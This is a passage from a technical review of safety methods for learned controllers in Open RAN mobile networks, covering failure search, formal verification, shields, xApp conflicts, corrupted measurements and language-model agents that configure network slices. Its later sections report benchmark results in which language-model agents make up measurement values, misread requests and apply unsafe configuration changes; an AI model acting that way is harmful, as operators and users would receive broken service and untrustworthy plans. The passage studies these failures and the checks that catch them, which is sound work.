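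Pensieve's quality score subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalled video, so the 16,000-second difference between the two choices amounts to 68,800 points. The base-10 logarithm of 68,800 is 4.84, which matches Pensieve's average gap. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that regret doesn't always exclude hopeless conditions. When a penalty has no upper limit, the search can produce a huge regret by comparing a terrible outcome with an even worse one. Setting a minimum bandwidth or capping the penalty would prevent this.

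REGUARD can also miss a link where Sage does badly if the reference methods, BBR, Cubic and NewReno, all do badly there too. Sage's regret would then look small even if some other method would do well on that link, and the outer search would turn to other conditions. Any gap that REGUARD does report is real, because the better method ran under the same conditions.

A rule can fire when the controller's decision was right. The four conditions in the Pensieve example would coincide about once in 20,000 normal decisions if they were independent, but slow downloads, long delays and a shallow buffer tend to occur together, so the true rate must be higher. The labels may add errors too. The paper defines a risky state as one from which the reference does better, but its formula tests only the regret of the whole episode, so a harmless decision in a bad episode could count as risky. The average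 gap under normal conditions still fell, so the rules did more good than harm there.

None of the three controllers schedules radio resources. The method could probably be adapted to a slice controller, with fixed splits, equal sharing and priority rules as the reference portfolio. It would need a simulator that can replay the same users, signals and interference for the controller and every reference policy, and the regret found would be only as realistic as that simulator.

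The time the rules take to run would limit where they could be used. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, and the rules added 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds, calculated from the reported shares of that interval. That delay would be acceptable in an xApp, but link adaptation inside a base station would need a much faster implementation.

### What formal verification can and cannot add

Formal verification software either proves that a neural network has a precisely stated property for every input in a given range or returns an input that violates the property. A search for failures cannot show that none remain, however long it runs.

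*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) proved two properties of Aurora, a learned congestion controller, for runs of any length. Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor.

For the first property, they showed that while conditions are excellent, Aurora raises its rate in at least one of any two consecutive decisions, whatever happened before. It therefore cannot go a whole run without raising its rate. This proof took a few seconds. The second property needed chains of five decisions, and each decision adds another copy of the neural network to the problem. That proof took about 4.5 hours, even though Aurora's network had only 48 hidden neurons.

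The proof guarantees only that Aurora will eventually raise its rate in excellent conditions. Aurora may still lower its rate first, as earlier work had shown it can. Amir and colleagues could also calculate a limit on how large this wrong step can be, which helps an engineer decide whether to tolerate it.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verified CMARS, a controller that assigns radio resource blocks to a network slice. They compared two copies of its neural network, given slightly different inputs, to check whether their allocations could differ widely.

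In a lightly loaded cell, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. Ordinary measurement noise could cause a change that small. A test on recorded traffic would probably miss the problem, because the recording would have to contain almost exactly the values that trigger it.

A verification result depends on the range of inputs covered as well as on the property. All three verification programs proved that Aurora satisfied three properties when each input stayed within the central 70 per cent of its range. Over the full ranges, one program found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time. Aurora had nine inputs in this test, so 70 per cent of each covers only about 4 per cent (0.7⁹) of all combinations and leaves out the extreme conditions that worry operators most.

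Network size is the other obstacle to verification. The CMARS network that jumped from 3 to 29 has about 2,700 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Ericsson's main link-adaptation network. When Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, the one with about a quarter of the parameters earned nearly the same reward, and about 45 per cent fewer verification questions about it went unanswered. Distillation might therefore make networks easier to verify as well as faster, since Ericsson's smallest student network was not much larger than the CMARS network.

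Even a complete proof of stability is little evidence of good performance, because a controller that always gives the same answer passes every stability test and is useless. Proving that Sage achieves nearly the best possible throughput would require a mathematical model of the queues, the links and the computer's networking software as well as the neural network. REGUARD avoids the need for such a model by running the real software, but it provides no proof.

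Verification can also guide training. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found that errors of up to 5 per cent in measured delay could make Orca, another learned congestion controller, leave much of a link unused. They added a term to Orca's training reward that measures how far the controller is from provably satisfying a property. When trained with a property about sending rates and delay, the new controller cut 95th-percentile delay by up to 78 per cent and used about as much bandwidth as before.

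A shield uses formal methods while the controller is running to block actions that could lead to an unsafe state. It can treat the learned policy as a black box, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that the shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In Open RAN, Lu and colleagues assign formal verification to the slower controller and runtime protection to the faster one.

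In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) tested a shield at Ericsson on a learned agent that tilts antennas in a simulated network of 21 cells. They built the shield's model from the agent's experience in the simulator, keeping only some of the measurements and sorting them into coarse bins. The shield blocked any action with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a violation. The share of safe states rose from 76 to 81.6 per cent under one safety requirement, and the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639 under another. They suggest that a stricter shield would do better, but it would still depend on a model that leaves out part of the network's state.

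## Several controllers on one network: conflicting actions and false measurements

The proofs, rules and shields in the previous section each concern a single controller. An Open RAN operator may run several xApps and rApps on the same cells, from different suppliers who may have tested each one only on its own. Even if every application works well, one can undo what another does. The applications also share a database of measurements, so false data in it can cause several of them to act wrongly at once.

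### Three ways to conflict

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) gives an example in which an energy-saving xApp set a cell's transmission power to 3 dBm (about 2 milliwatts). A second xApp, designed to prevent lost connections as phones move, then set it to 50 dBm (100 watts).

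In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same outcome. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps in Open Radio Access* (2023) describes a load-balancing xApp that adjusts how strongly phones favour each cell, and a handover xApp that adjusts how much better a neighbouring cell's signal must be, and for how long, before a phone moves to it. Both adjustments in effect shift the boundary between cells. Two xApps can "ping-pong" a user between cells in this way, according to the O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023).

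Other conflicts are called implicit because they become evident only in operation. One application may change the conditions another was trained for. Lu and colleagues note that independently built xApps and rApps can make the network "non-stationary", meaning that the results of a given action keep changing. For example, if a slice controller was trained on evenly loaded cells, an energy-saving application that concentrates night traffic in one cell creates a distribution shift, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

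### Switching off a cell while users arrive

Suppose cell A carries 60 Mbps and its neighbour B carries 10 Mbps. An energy-saving application switches B off when B carries less than 20 Mbps, and back on when A carries more than 80 Mbps. A load balancer moves half the difference to the less loaded cell when the two loads differ by more than 30 Mbps.

Either application works well alone. The energy-saving one leaves 70 Mbps on A and lets B sleep, while the load balancer leaves 35 on each. When both run, the result depends on timing:

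| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| The load balancer acts, then the energy application acts on its old reading | B shuts down while carrying 35 Mbps, and those connections drop |
| The load balancer acts, then the energy application takes a new reading | B carries more than 20 Mbps, so it stays on and saves no energy |
| The energy application acts, then the load balancer takes a new reading | B reports no load, so the load balancer keeps trying to move 35 Mbps to a cell that is off |

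*Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing by O-RAN RIC* (Akman, Tehrani et al., 2024) describes a remedy tested with applications from two suppliers. The energy-saving rApp sends a policy that forbids the use of the cell it plans to switch off. The traffic-steering xApp then moves users to other cells, and the rApp switches the cell off once it has no connections. In one test, ten phones moved from a forbidden cell to one that had been serving two. In a second version, the xApp receives a notice whenever a cell is about to be switched off, so the rApp needs no information about the xApp.

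The tests used an emulated network based on data from 13 Vodafone sites. Akman and colleagues report 99.999 per cent accessibility and a 25 per cent energy saving on the capacity layers, the extra frequency bands that a site can switch off when traffic is low. Vodafone's *Open RAN Handbook 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that the 25 per cent is the average share of time those layers were off. A whole site would save a smaller share of its electricity, since the basic coverage layer never switches off. Akman and colleagues report no run without coordination, so the tests don't show how much harm the coordination prevented.

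### Conflicts on a five-phone testbed

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran conflicting xApps on a real 5G cell with five commercial phones and three slices. One xApp starts by splitting the cell 34, 33 and 33 per cent between the slices. About every four seconds, it takes a quarter of the starting share from any slice using less than half of that share, and gives five percentage points to slices that need more. A second xApp guarantees one phone in each slice 40 per cent of the whole cell.

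Over 17 minutes, a detector that read the xApps' commands logged three kinds of event:

| Event | Times logged |
|---|---|
| A phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's share | 147 |
| The guarantees together exceed the cell's capacity | 49 |
| A slice's share changes repeatedly in a short time | 11 |

The test's design made the first two kinds inevitable. A slice's share never exceeds 39 per cent, and three guarantees of 40 per cent add up to 120 per cent. So each time the second xApp acted, it broke three slice limits and one cell limit, which is why 147 is three times 49. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The counts show that the detector recognises conflicts in real commands, but they are weak evidence of how often commercial xApps would conflict.

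These figures don't measure harm to users either. Sinha and colleagues did not record how each event affected the phones, and the base station enforced the slice limits loosely. In the busier of two periods analysed, slices used more than their share in 39 per cent of readings. Two commands can therefore conflict without leaving any phone short of capacity.

### Predicting a conflict before deployment

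*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways for operators to find conflicts before customers notice them. One system, PACIFISTA, runs applications in a test environment and builds a statistical profile of each one's behaviour. It then computes a conflict score from the distance between profiles, and the operator blocks combinations that score above a chosen threshold.

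Suppose an energy-saving xApp sets the power below 20 dBm in 90 per cent of its test decisions and a coverage xApp does so in 5 per cent. The gap of 85 percentage points suggests a severe conflict. If the figures were 25 and 20 per cent, the two could probably run together. Profiling each application alone also takes less work than testing every pair, because 20 applications need only 20 profiles but form 190 pairs.

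However, profiling each application separately cannot show how it behaves after another application has changed its conditions, so this method is likely to miss the third kind of conflict. The profiles also cover only the traffic and radio conditions in the test environment.

### Priority, compromise and delay

The simplest way to resolve a conflict in a live network is to give one application priority, though this works against the other's goal. In the transmission-power example, putting energy saving first improved energy efficiency, while putting mobility first reduced link failures and unnecessary handovers. A compromise method called QACM did best on both energy efficiency and handovers. It looks for a value that meets the service targets of as many xApps as possible, so it needs predictions of how each value would affect each xApp.

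Some conflicts may disappear before the controller needs to act. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with a coverage xApp that raises transmission power and an energy-saving xApp that lowers it. Their controller predicts the weakest phone signal after both requests take effect. The operator's minimum is −95 dBm, and 95 per cent of past prediction errors were within 3.36 decibels. This gives three cases:

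- At −91.64 dBm or above, even a large error would leave the signal acceptable, so the controller allows both requests.
- Below −98.36 dBm, even a favourable error would leave it too weak, so the controller reduces or blocks the power cut.
- In between, it withholds the cut and waits for new measurements, for at most one second.

| Policy | Throughput | Radio energy | Decisions with the weakest signal below the minimum |
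|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 68.4 Mbps | 4,513 J | 92.8% |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.8 Mbps | 4,426 J | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 Mbps | 4,396 J | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three measures, but the signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions. The paper's statistical safety guarantee applies only to conflicts that the controller allows, which were 4.8 per cent of the total. The reported 30 per cent cut in interventions does not count delays as interventions. In one run with 400 conflicts, the controller intervened fully in 280 and delayed another 101, so it changed the xApps' requests in 381 cases.

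The published rules also don't explain why triage beat fixed priority by so much. When the signal is weak, both methods allow the power increase and block the cut. Where they differ, triage allows more of the cut. That should make the weakest signal weaker, yet the share of decisions below the minimum fell by 20 percentage points. The gain needs an explanation before an operator relies on it.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes an earlier version from the same group, which weighs the cost of each intervention against its benefit. The controller acted on 19.8 per cent of conflicts, delayed 66.8 per cent and allowed the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. But if only the 19.8 per cent count as interventions, its total net benefit was about 0.198 × 3.9 = 0.77 times that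 of always intervening, or 23 per cent lower. Being selective raises the average benefit partly by leaving out interventions with small but positive benefits.

### Testing actions on a digital twin

Almohammedi and colleagues use a digital twin to choose a compromise between two requests for transmission power. The twin predicts the results of 21 settings between the two, and the controller applies the one with the best predicted result. If the weighted average of the twin's recent prediction errors reaches a threshold, the controller returns to the setting that has worked best on the live network.

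In a simulation of seven cells, the twin's estimate of the neighbouring cells' power was deliberately made wrong by 10 decibels. With one setting of the operator's priorities, a controller that always relied on the twin had a regret of 11.19, compared with 0.55 for one that checked it. Total throughput was about 53 Mbps without the check and 64 Mbps with it. When the twin was accurate, the controller that always relied on it had no regret.

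The check takes time to respond. With the paper's settings, a constant error of 2 crosses the threshold of 1 after two decisions, and a constant error of 1.1 crosses it after seven. An error that stays below 1 never crosses it. The fallback also relies on the twin being accurate for the first ten decisions and on the best setting staying roughly the same afterwards. If traffic changes, that setting may become a poor choice.

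### Joint training

Learned xApps can also avoid conflicts by exchanging their intended actions and training together. In work that Almohammedi and colleagues review, this approach was used for two xApps, one controlling resource blocks and the other power. They achieved higher throughput and lost fewer packets than the same kinds of agent acting independently. Another group distilled several xApps into a single controller, which removes conflicts among them.

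Both methods require suppliers to share information or let someone else modify their products, which partly defeats the purpose of Open RAN. A merged controller would probably also need retraining whenever one of the original applications changed. A scheduler that decides which xApps may run at a given time avoids joint training, but the network loses any benefit from the inactive ones.

### Corrupted measurements

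All these methods rely on accurate measurements. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN based*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when data in the controller's database is corrupted. They used a radio testbed and two versions of an xApp that detects interference, each with different inputs.

| Input | Accuracy with true data | With corrupted data | With corrupted data and a defence |
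|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the radio spectrum | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Performance measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

The xApp only decides whether interference is present, so guessing would be right about half the time if both cases were equally common. An accuracy of 0 per cent means the corrupted data led it to the wrong answer every time, which random measurement noise would be very unlikely to do.

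The defence was distillation, which Ericsson also used to shrink its link-adaptation policy. Here it was meant to make the student network less sensitive to small input changes. Distillation worked better than adversarial training, which adds corrupted examples to the training data. It takes place before deployment, so it needn't add a step to the xApp's control loop. But the high accuracy was measured against the corruption in this test, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find input changes that still cause errors.

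A defence can be fast but inaccurate. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that look for attacks in a network's control messages. An older learned detector stopped working when given altered records. A detector based on a large language model kept running and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per message, well within an xApp's 1-second limit, but its F1 score was only 0.09 to 0.32. On unaltered records, the older detector scored above 0.75 in most set-ups.

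*Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) points out that an authenticated radio unit can still report false measurements. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes runtime attestation, which compares a running application with a trusted reference to detect unauthorised changes. This can expose a modified xApp, but not false data sent to an unmodified one. According to *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), several other safeguards are designed to detect malicious phones and do not specifically protect the controller.

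### Telling shift, conflict and tampering apart

A natural shift, a conflict and tampering can all look the same to an operator, whose learned controller used to work well and now performs badly. The detector in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) starts from the timing. When a performance measure crosses its limit, the detector finds the latest parameter that an xApp changed, then looks up which measures and applications depend on it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because if xApps send commands every half second, some command will come shortly before almost any fault. Other checks separate the causes better:

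| Check | Natural shift | Conflict | Tampering with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the database with an independent measurement | They agree | They agree | They differ |
| Pause the other application at random times | The problem continues | The problem eases during the pauses | The problem continues, unless that application is the source |
| Look at similar cells | Many have the same problem | Only cells where both applications act have it | Only cells with altered records have it |

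Sinha and colleagues counted each phone's traffic in the core network because the base station's counters did not show which slice a phone belonged to. This gave them a suitable independent measurement. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* recommends continuously comparing measurements from several radio units. Neither check catches every false measurement. If phones send false reports, the database will match what the base station received, and only a measurement that doesn't depend on those phones can reveal the error.

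Sinha and colleagues could not tell whether the second xApp caused the 11 repeated changes on the five-phone testbed, because ordinary traffic that kept crossing a threshold would have produced the same pattern. Replaying the same traffic with that xApp switched off, as in the pause test, would have given a clearer answer. A confirmed conflict may also be deliberate, since Chiejina and colleagues include malicious xApps that oppose other controllers' decisions in their list of known threats.

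The cause matters because retraining, the usual response to a natural shift, can make the other two problems worse. If the database contains false values, the model learns from them. If two applications conflict, the model adapts to the other application's current behaviour and may fail again when that application's supplier updates it.

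## Language-model agents that manage network capacity

A language-model agent can start from a request in ordinary words, such as one for a network slice for live sports video, whereas trained schedulers take in measurements and choose from a fixed list of actions. The agent's large language model identifies the kind of service the request needs, calls tools (ordinary programs that look up signal quality or calculate data rates) and combines the results into a plan.

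One language-model system described below took 3.8 seconds on average to produce a plan. In that time, a 5G scheduler with half-millisecond slots would make about 7,600 decisions. Researchers therefore tend to let the language model set goals and limits, and leave the fast decisions to other software. The model in *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) acts at intervals of minutes, summarising what faster reinforcement-learning controllers have done and adjusting each slice's budget. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026) describes A1GENT, which turns an operator's request into a policy with fixed fields and keeps the near-real-time controller deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same action.

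### One request, from wording to configuration

*Agentic AI Empowered Intent-Based Networking for 6G* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full trace of one request. An operator asks for a network slice for a robotic assembly line in an industrial park, with latency under 5 ms and high reliability. Three agents handle the request, all running on Llama 3.3 70B but with different instructions.

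1. A coordinator classifies the request as a low-latency service, based on the 5 ms limit and the mention of safety. It asks a radio specialist which frequency band to use.
2. The radio specialist receives the state of the network. The local sector is 60 per cent loaded and has spare spectrum in three bands. The specialist recommends the middle band because its signals penetrate an industrial site better than those of the highest band.
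3. A core-network specialist compares four data centres. Three are 10 to 35 ms away, which is too slow. The fourth, beside the factory, is 3 ms away and has enough spare computing power.
4. The coordinator checks that the two recommendations fit together, then issues a configuration that names the sector, the band and the data centre.

The configuration does not assign any resource blocks, so the scheduler still has to do that.

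Jiang and colleagues tested 12 requests on a simulated network and compared each configuration with an expert's. A full match scored 1, and a match on two of the three choices scored 0.5. A separate technical score combined latency, choice of band and congestion.

| Method | Agreement with expert | Technical score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.67 | 0.75 | 3.8 s |
| One agent | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.8 s |
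| One prompt, no further steps | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.6 s |
| Keyword rules | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.1 s |

The rules matched "ultra-low latency" but not phrases such as "instantaneous connectivity". The rules tied for the best technical score, so the language model's advantage was in interpreting the request. With only 12 requests, the gap between three agents and one amounts to about half a point on a single request.

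A slice configuration can match the expert's and still not meet the request. The agents' configuration for a rural ambulance matched the expert's exactly. The study lists this request among services that need latency below 10 ms, but the data centre nearest the only rural sector is 25 ms away. An operator would need a warning about this, and neither score measures whether the agents give one.

### WirelessAgent and the optimiser that beat it

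*WirelessAgent* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built from four modules. The perception module turns incoming text and radio data into a description the model can use, and the memory module stores earlier allocations. The planning module breaks the task into steps and retrieves similar examples. The action module calls the tools and issues the result.

The test simulated a base station on a Hong Kong university campus. Thirty users arrived one at a time, each with a request in words and a signal-quality value. The base station had 90 MHz for a broadband slice, where each user got 6 to 20 MHz, and 30 MHz for a low-latency slice, where each got 1 to 5 MHz. For each arrival, the agent interpreted the request, chose a slice, assigned bandwidth and checked the limits. If a slice was full, the agent could take bandwidth back from existing users.

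The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3. One baseline used the same model and instructions but had no tools. The other, labelled rule-based in the paper, was a mathematical optimiser that already knew the right slice for every user. The table scales bandwidth use so that the optimiser's is 100.

| Method | Relative bandwidth use | Users supported |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 66 | 15 |
| WirelessAgent | 96 | 25 |
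| Optimiser | 100 | 26 |

The paper's headline results, which restate these figures, are that WirelessAgent used 44.4 per cent more bandwidth than the model without tools and 4.3 per cent less than the optimiser. The model without tools often broke the bandwidth limits, so the 44.4 per cent difference mostly reflects the value of the software around the model.

The agent can interpret a customer's request, which the optimiser cannot do. When Tong, Guo and colleagues gave eight language models example requests for reference, all eight matched every user to the right slice. Their allocations used between 61 and 75 per cent of the total bandwidth, so the models differed only in how they allocated it, a problem the optimiser solves exactly. If a language model had chosen only the slice and the optimiser had assigned the bandwidth, the result should therefore have been optimal for these users,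 though the study did not test this combination. The operator would not need the language model if customers picked their service from a menu.

Bandwidth use is also a poor measure of service, because it can rise when an agent gives users the wrong service. Without the example requests, the models misread two or three of the 30 requests, but DeepSeek-V3's bandwidth use rose from 70.8 to 72.8 per cent and it supported one more user. The agent had put some broadband users in the low-latency slice, where they took up less bandwidth and left room for others.

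### Symbiotic agents: a language model that tunes a controller

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic agents*, gave the arithmetic to conventional software. Their first agent keeps a slice's throughput near a target by changing its share of the cell's resource blocks. A simple controller does the fast work:

new share = current share + K × (target − measured throughput)

The language model adjusts only K, which sets the size of each correction. It does this when the controller has recently needed more than two corrections on average to reach a target, and its input includes up to ten earlier values of K with their results.

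The right K depends on the signal. If each percentage point of the cell carries g Mbps, one correction leaves a fraction 1 − K × g of the error. The tests replayed signal records from 78 vehicle journeys on a 5G testbed, where the cell's capacity fell from 120 to 30 Mbps in places, lowering g from 1.2 to 0.3.

| K | Error left, strong signal | Error left, weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% | 97% |
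| 0.75 | 10% | 78% |
| 1.50 | −80% (overshoots) | 55% |

In this simplified model, any K above 1.67 makes the errors grow when the signal is strong. In a published example, the language model raised K to 1.5 after the signal weakened, and its instructions allowed any positive number. A fixed upper limit on K would be a sensible safeguard.

The target was 20 Mbps, and the table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in Mbps.

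| Model | Language model alone | Language model tuning the controller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Not listed | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Not listed | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not listed | 21.7 |

The abstract reports a fivefold cut in errors, but the cut ranges from about threefold with GPT-4o to tenfold with Llama 3.1 8B. Without a language model, the controller had an error of 4.5 when an engineer had tuned K and 12.0 when K was badly set. The language model therefore replaced the engineer's tuning but did not improve on it. The two smallest models could not replace the tuning. Llama 3.2 1B barely changed the badly set controller's error, and Gemma 2 2B did worse than leaving K unchanged.

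A self-adjusting formula might have done the same job. If 25 per cent of the cell carries 7.5 Mbps and the target is 20 Mbps, multiplying the share by 20/7.5 gives 67 per cent, which is correct if throughput is proportional to the share. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein compared their agent with other learning methods but not with such a formula.

Model size made little difference above 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B answered in 82 ms, fast enough for an xApp, and needed 2 GB of graphics memory. The paper reports a 99.9 per cent saving in memory relative to GPT-4o, using a rough figure of 3,500 GB for that model. The saving is 95 per cent relative to Llama 3.3 70B, which was about as accurate as the 3B model.

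In a second experiment, agents negotiated a shared throughput target on behalf of several customers. An optimiser first calculated a range likely to contain the best compromise, and every agent's prompt included that range. GPT-4o's average error fell from 9.0 to 0.6 Mbps, which is unsurprising because the range nearly gave the agents the answer. The optimiser alone had an error of 0.9 Mbps.

A final demonstration combined both kinds of agent and used 44 per cent fewer resource blocks than with a fixed target of 55 Mbps. Much of this saving came from providing less service. When the signal weakened, the agents agreed on 13 Mbps, although the cell could carry 30, and later switched the radio off for about 100 seconds.

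### Newer models and faulty measurements

A measurement that an agent used in its plan may expire or conflict with another source before the network applies the plan. In *WirelessOpsAgent*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 600 such cases from wireless calculations, slicing and handovers. They renamed fields, changed units, made readings older, made sources unavailable or introduced contradictions. The right response was to apply the change in 200 cases, wait for a newer reading in 100, query a source again in 100 and refer the case to a person in 200.

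The researchers tested three models with a direct prompt, then with a system of checks around the model. The checks record the source, unit and age of every important value and repair what they can, for example by converting a unit. Fixed rules then choose the response.

| Model | Right response: direct, with checks | Unsafe changes: direct, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.8%, 97.2% | 49.0%, 7.8% |
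| Qwen3-8B | 67.5%, 98.3% | 47.5%, 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0%, 97.5% | 88.7%, 10.3% |

A program that always applies the change would choose the right response 33 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a direct prompt did little better. Its unsafe-change rate of 88.7 per cent amounts to 532 unsafe changes, but holding back was the right response in only 400 cases. So in at least 132 cases, applying a change was right but the change was faulty, for instance because the plan was incomplete or broke a limit.

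With the checks, none of the three models applied a change in any of the 400 cases that called for holding back. Of the 47 changes by GPT-5.4-mini that were still scored as unsafe, 39 were scored wrongly because the scoring program treated harmless differences between sources as conflicts. Lu, Zuo and colleagues found this error after finalizing the benchmark and kept the original scores.

The near-perfect response rates mainly show that software can apply a known policy to messy data, because the rules that choose the response closely follow the rules that define the right answer. Qwen3-8B had the best response rate with checks despite the lowest score on the underlying wireless tasks, which also suggests that the high rates came mostly from the rules. To get similar results, an operator would have to write an equally complete policy for its own network.

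The benchmark contains far more faults than a network would have on a normal day, so the 88.7 per cent figure does not estimate how often an agent would act unsafely in use. More capable models have appeared since, so the results for direct prompts may already be out of date.

### Agents that advise and agents that act

*TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from AT&T and the industry body GSMA, tests agents that advise engineers on faults. The agents look up measurements, recommend a new setting and open a repair ticket. Their configuration tool only simulates changes.

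In *SlicePlanner*, Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili (2026) tested a system that changes network settings itself, using a laboratory cell with commercial 5G modems. They list language models among the paper's topics, but the system ranks possible settings with ordinary arithmetic. When service deteriorates, the system considers changing one setting, such as a slice's share of resource blocks, and estimates the effect from past records. If throughput and latency have equal weight, a setting that is expected to raise throughput by 10 per cent and cut latency by 20 per cent scores 0.15. The system rejects any setting that would break a slice's limits under a pessimistic estimate, applies the highest-scoring setting that remains and measures the result. If service has not improved, it restores the old setting.

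SlicePlanner cut breaches of the latency limit by up to 86 per cent compared with fixed slices and 50 per cent compared with a reinforcement-learning controller. If both figures came from the same test, 100 breaches with fixed slices would become 28 with the reinforcement-learning controller and 14 with SlicePlanner. Restoring the old setting limits how long a mistake lasts, but users get worse service until the measurements reveal it. The system could also keep a useless change if traffic happened to fall at the same time.

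All the results in this section come from simulations, benchmarks and laboratory networks. There appears to be no public record of a language-model agent disrupting a live mobile network.

### Typical mistakes and the checks that catch them

An agent can misread a request or contradict its own reading. In an example in the WirelessAgent paper, the model without tools assigns a sports viewer to the broadband slice, but in its final line it lists the low-latency slice with 227 Mbps and a latency of 50 ms, although that slice allows at most 100 Mbps and 10 ms. This may be an editing error in the paper, but a program that checks each output against the slice's limits would reject it. The same program would accept a broadband user wrongly placed in the low-latency slice if the allocation, such as 5 MHz, was valid for that slice. To catch that mistake, the agent has to show the customer or operator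 its interpretation, such as the type of service and the target speed, and get confirmation before it acts.

Agents also make up values. Some tasks in *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leave out the user's signal quality, so the agent has to look it up with a tool. An agent that makes up a value instead gets the data rate wrong, and other parts of the plan may depend on that rate. The remedy is to accept a number only with a record of the measurement or tool call that produced it, though this does not help if the measurement itself is false.

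Calculation errors are common too. *WirelessBench* attributes 31 per cent of errors to the wrong formula, 28 per cent to a break in the reasoning, 23 per cent to a wrong unit or order of magnitude and 18 per cent to arithmetic. Confusing two common units of power, dBm and dBW, changes the result a thousandfold. GPT-4o alone scored 68 per cent on the benchmark, and an agent with tools scored about 85 per cent. Part of the gap arose because only the agent could look up signal quality.

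A calculator that keeps track of units catches the last two kinds of error, but it will also compute a wrong formula if given one. WirelessAgent's instructions add a multiplier to Shannon's formula, which gives the theoretical limit on a channel's data rate. In the sports example, this version yields 227 Mbps for 15 MHz. The standard formula gives 75 Mbps at the same assumed signal strength, which is below the broadband slice's minimum of 100 Mbps. The paper calls the multiplier an engineering coefficient, and it may be deliberate. Comparing predicted rates with measured ones would show whether it is justified.

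Finally, an agent can respond differently to the same request. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a test on general questions in which agents averaged 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of a task. Inconsistency also predicted failure. *TelcoAgent-Bench* measures a related problem by giving an agent 30 variations of the same fault and comparing the order of its tool calls with the required order. Bariah and colleagues found that recent models understood the problems reasonably well but struggled to follow the required steps consistently.

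Before an agent acts, an operator can run the request several times in different wordings and require the same configuration each time. This catches unstable answers but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. Jiang and colleagues found such a mistake by comparing their core-network specialist agent's choices with an expert's. The agent kept choosing the fastest data centre, even for traffic that could wait, because its instructions called the cheaper regional centres "acceptable". They told it to "prefer" those centres for such traffic and added examples, which raised agreement with the expert from 0.667 to 0.708, a gain of half a point across the 12 requests.

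## Rules and conditions for letting agents control a network

How much authority an operator can safely give an agent depends on how fast the agent acts and how far a mistake would spread. An engineer can review a language-model agent's plan before the network applies it, but a scheduler makes decisions too quickly for anyone to check each one.

### From assisting people to coordinating the network

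In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president at the French operator Orange, described four steps for handing control of a network to software. The software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set limits, and finally coordinates work across parts of the network. Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust and prove the business value at each step.

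To save energy, an agent might start by charting how busy each cell is at night. It could then propose cells to switch off, and later switch them off itself as long as coverage stays above a fixed minimum. In the last stage, it would coordinate shutdowns with the agents that steer traffic and manage the core network.

The industry also has a numbered scale of network autonomy, which 3GPP defines in the specification *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (ETSI, 2024). The scale divides network management into five tasks: observing, analysing, deciding, carrying out the decision and setting the goal.

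| Level | What the system does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself | Every task, with tools if they want them |
| 1 | Helps to collect information and carry out changes | Analysis, decisions and goals |
| 2 | Carries out changes and helps to find the causes of problems | Decisions and goals |
| 3 | Also observes the network and takes part in decisions | A share of the decisions, and the goals |
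| 4 | Observes, analyses, decides and acts | A share in setting the goals |
| 5 | Everything, including the goals | Optional supervision |

At level 4, people still choose the goal and the software works out how to reach it, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*.

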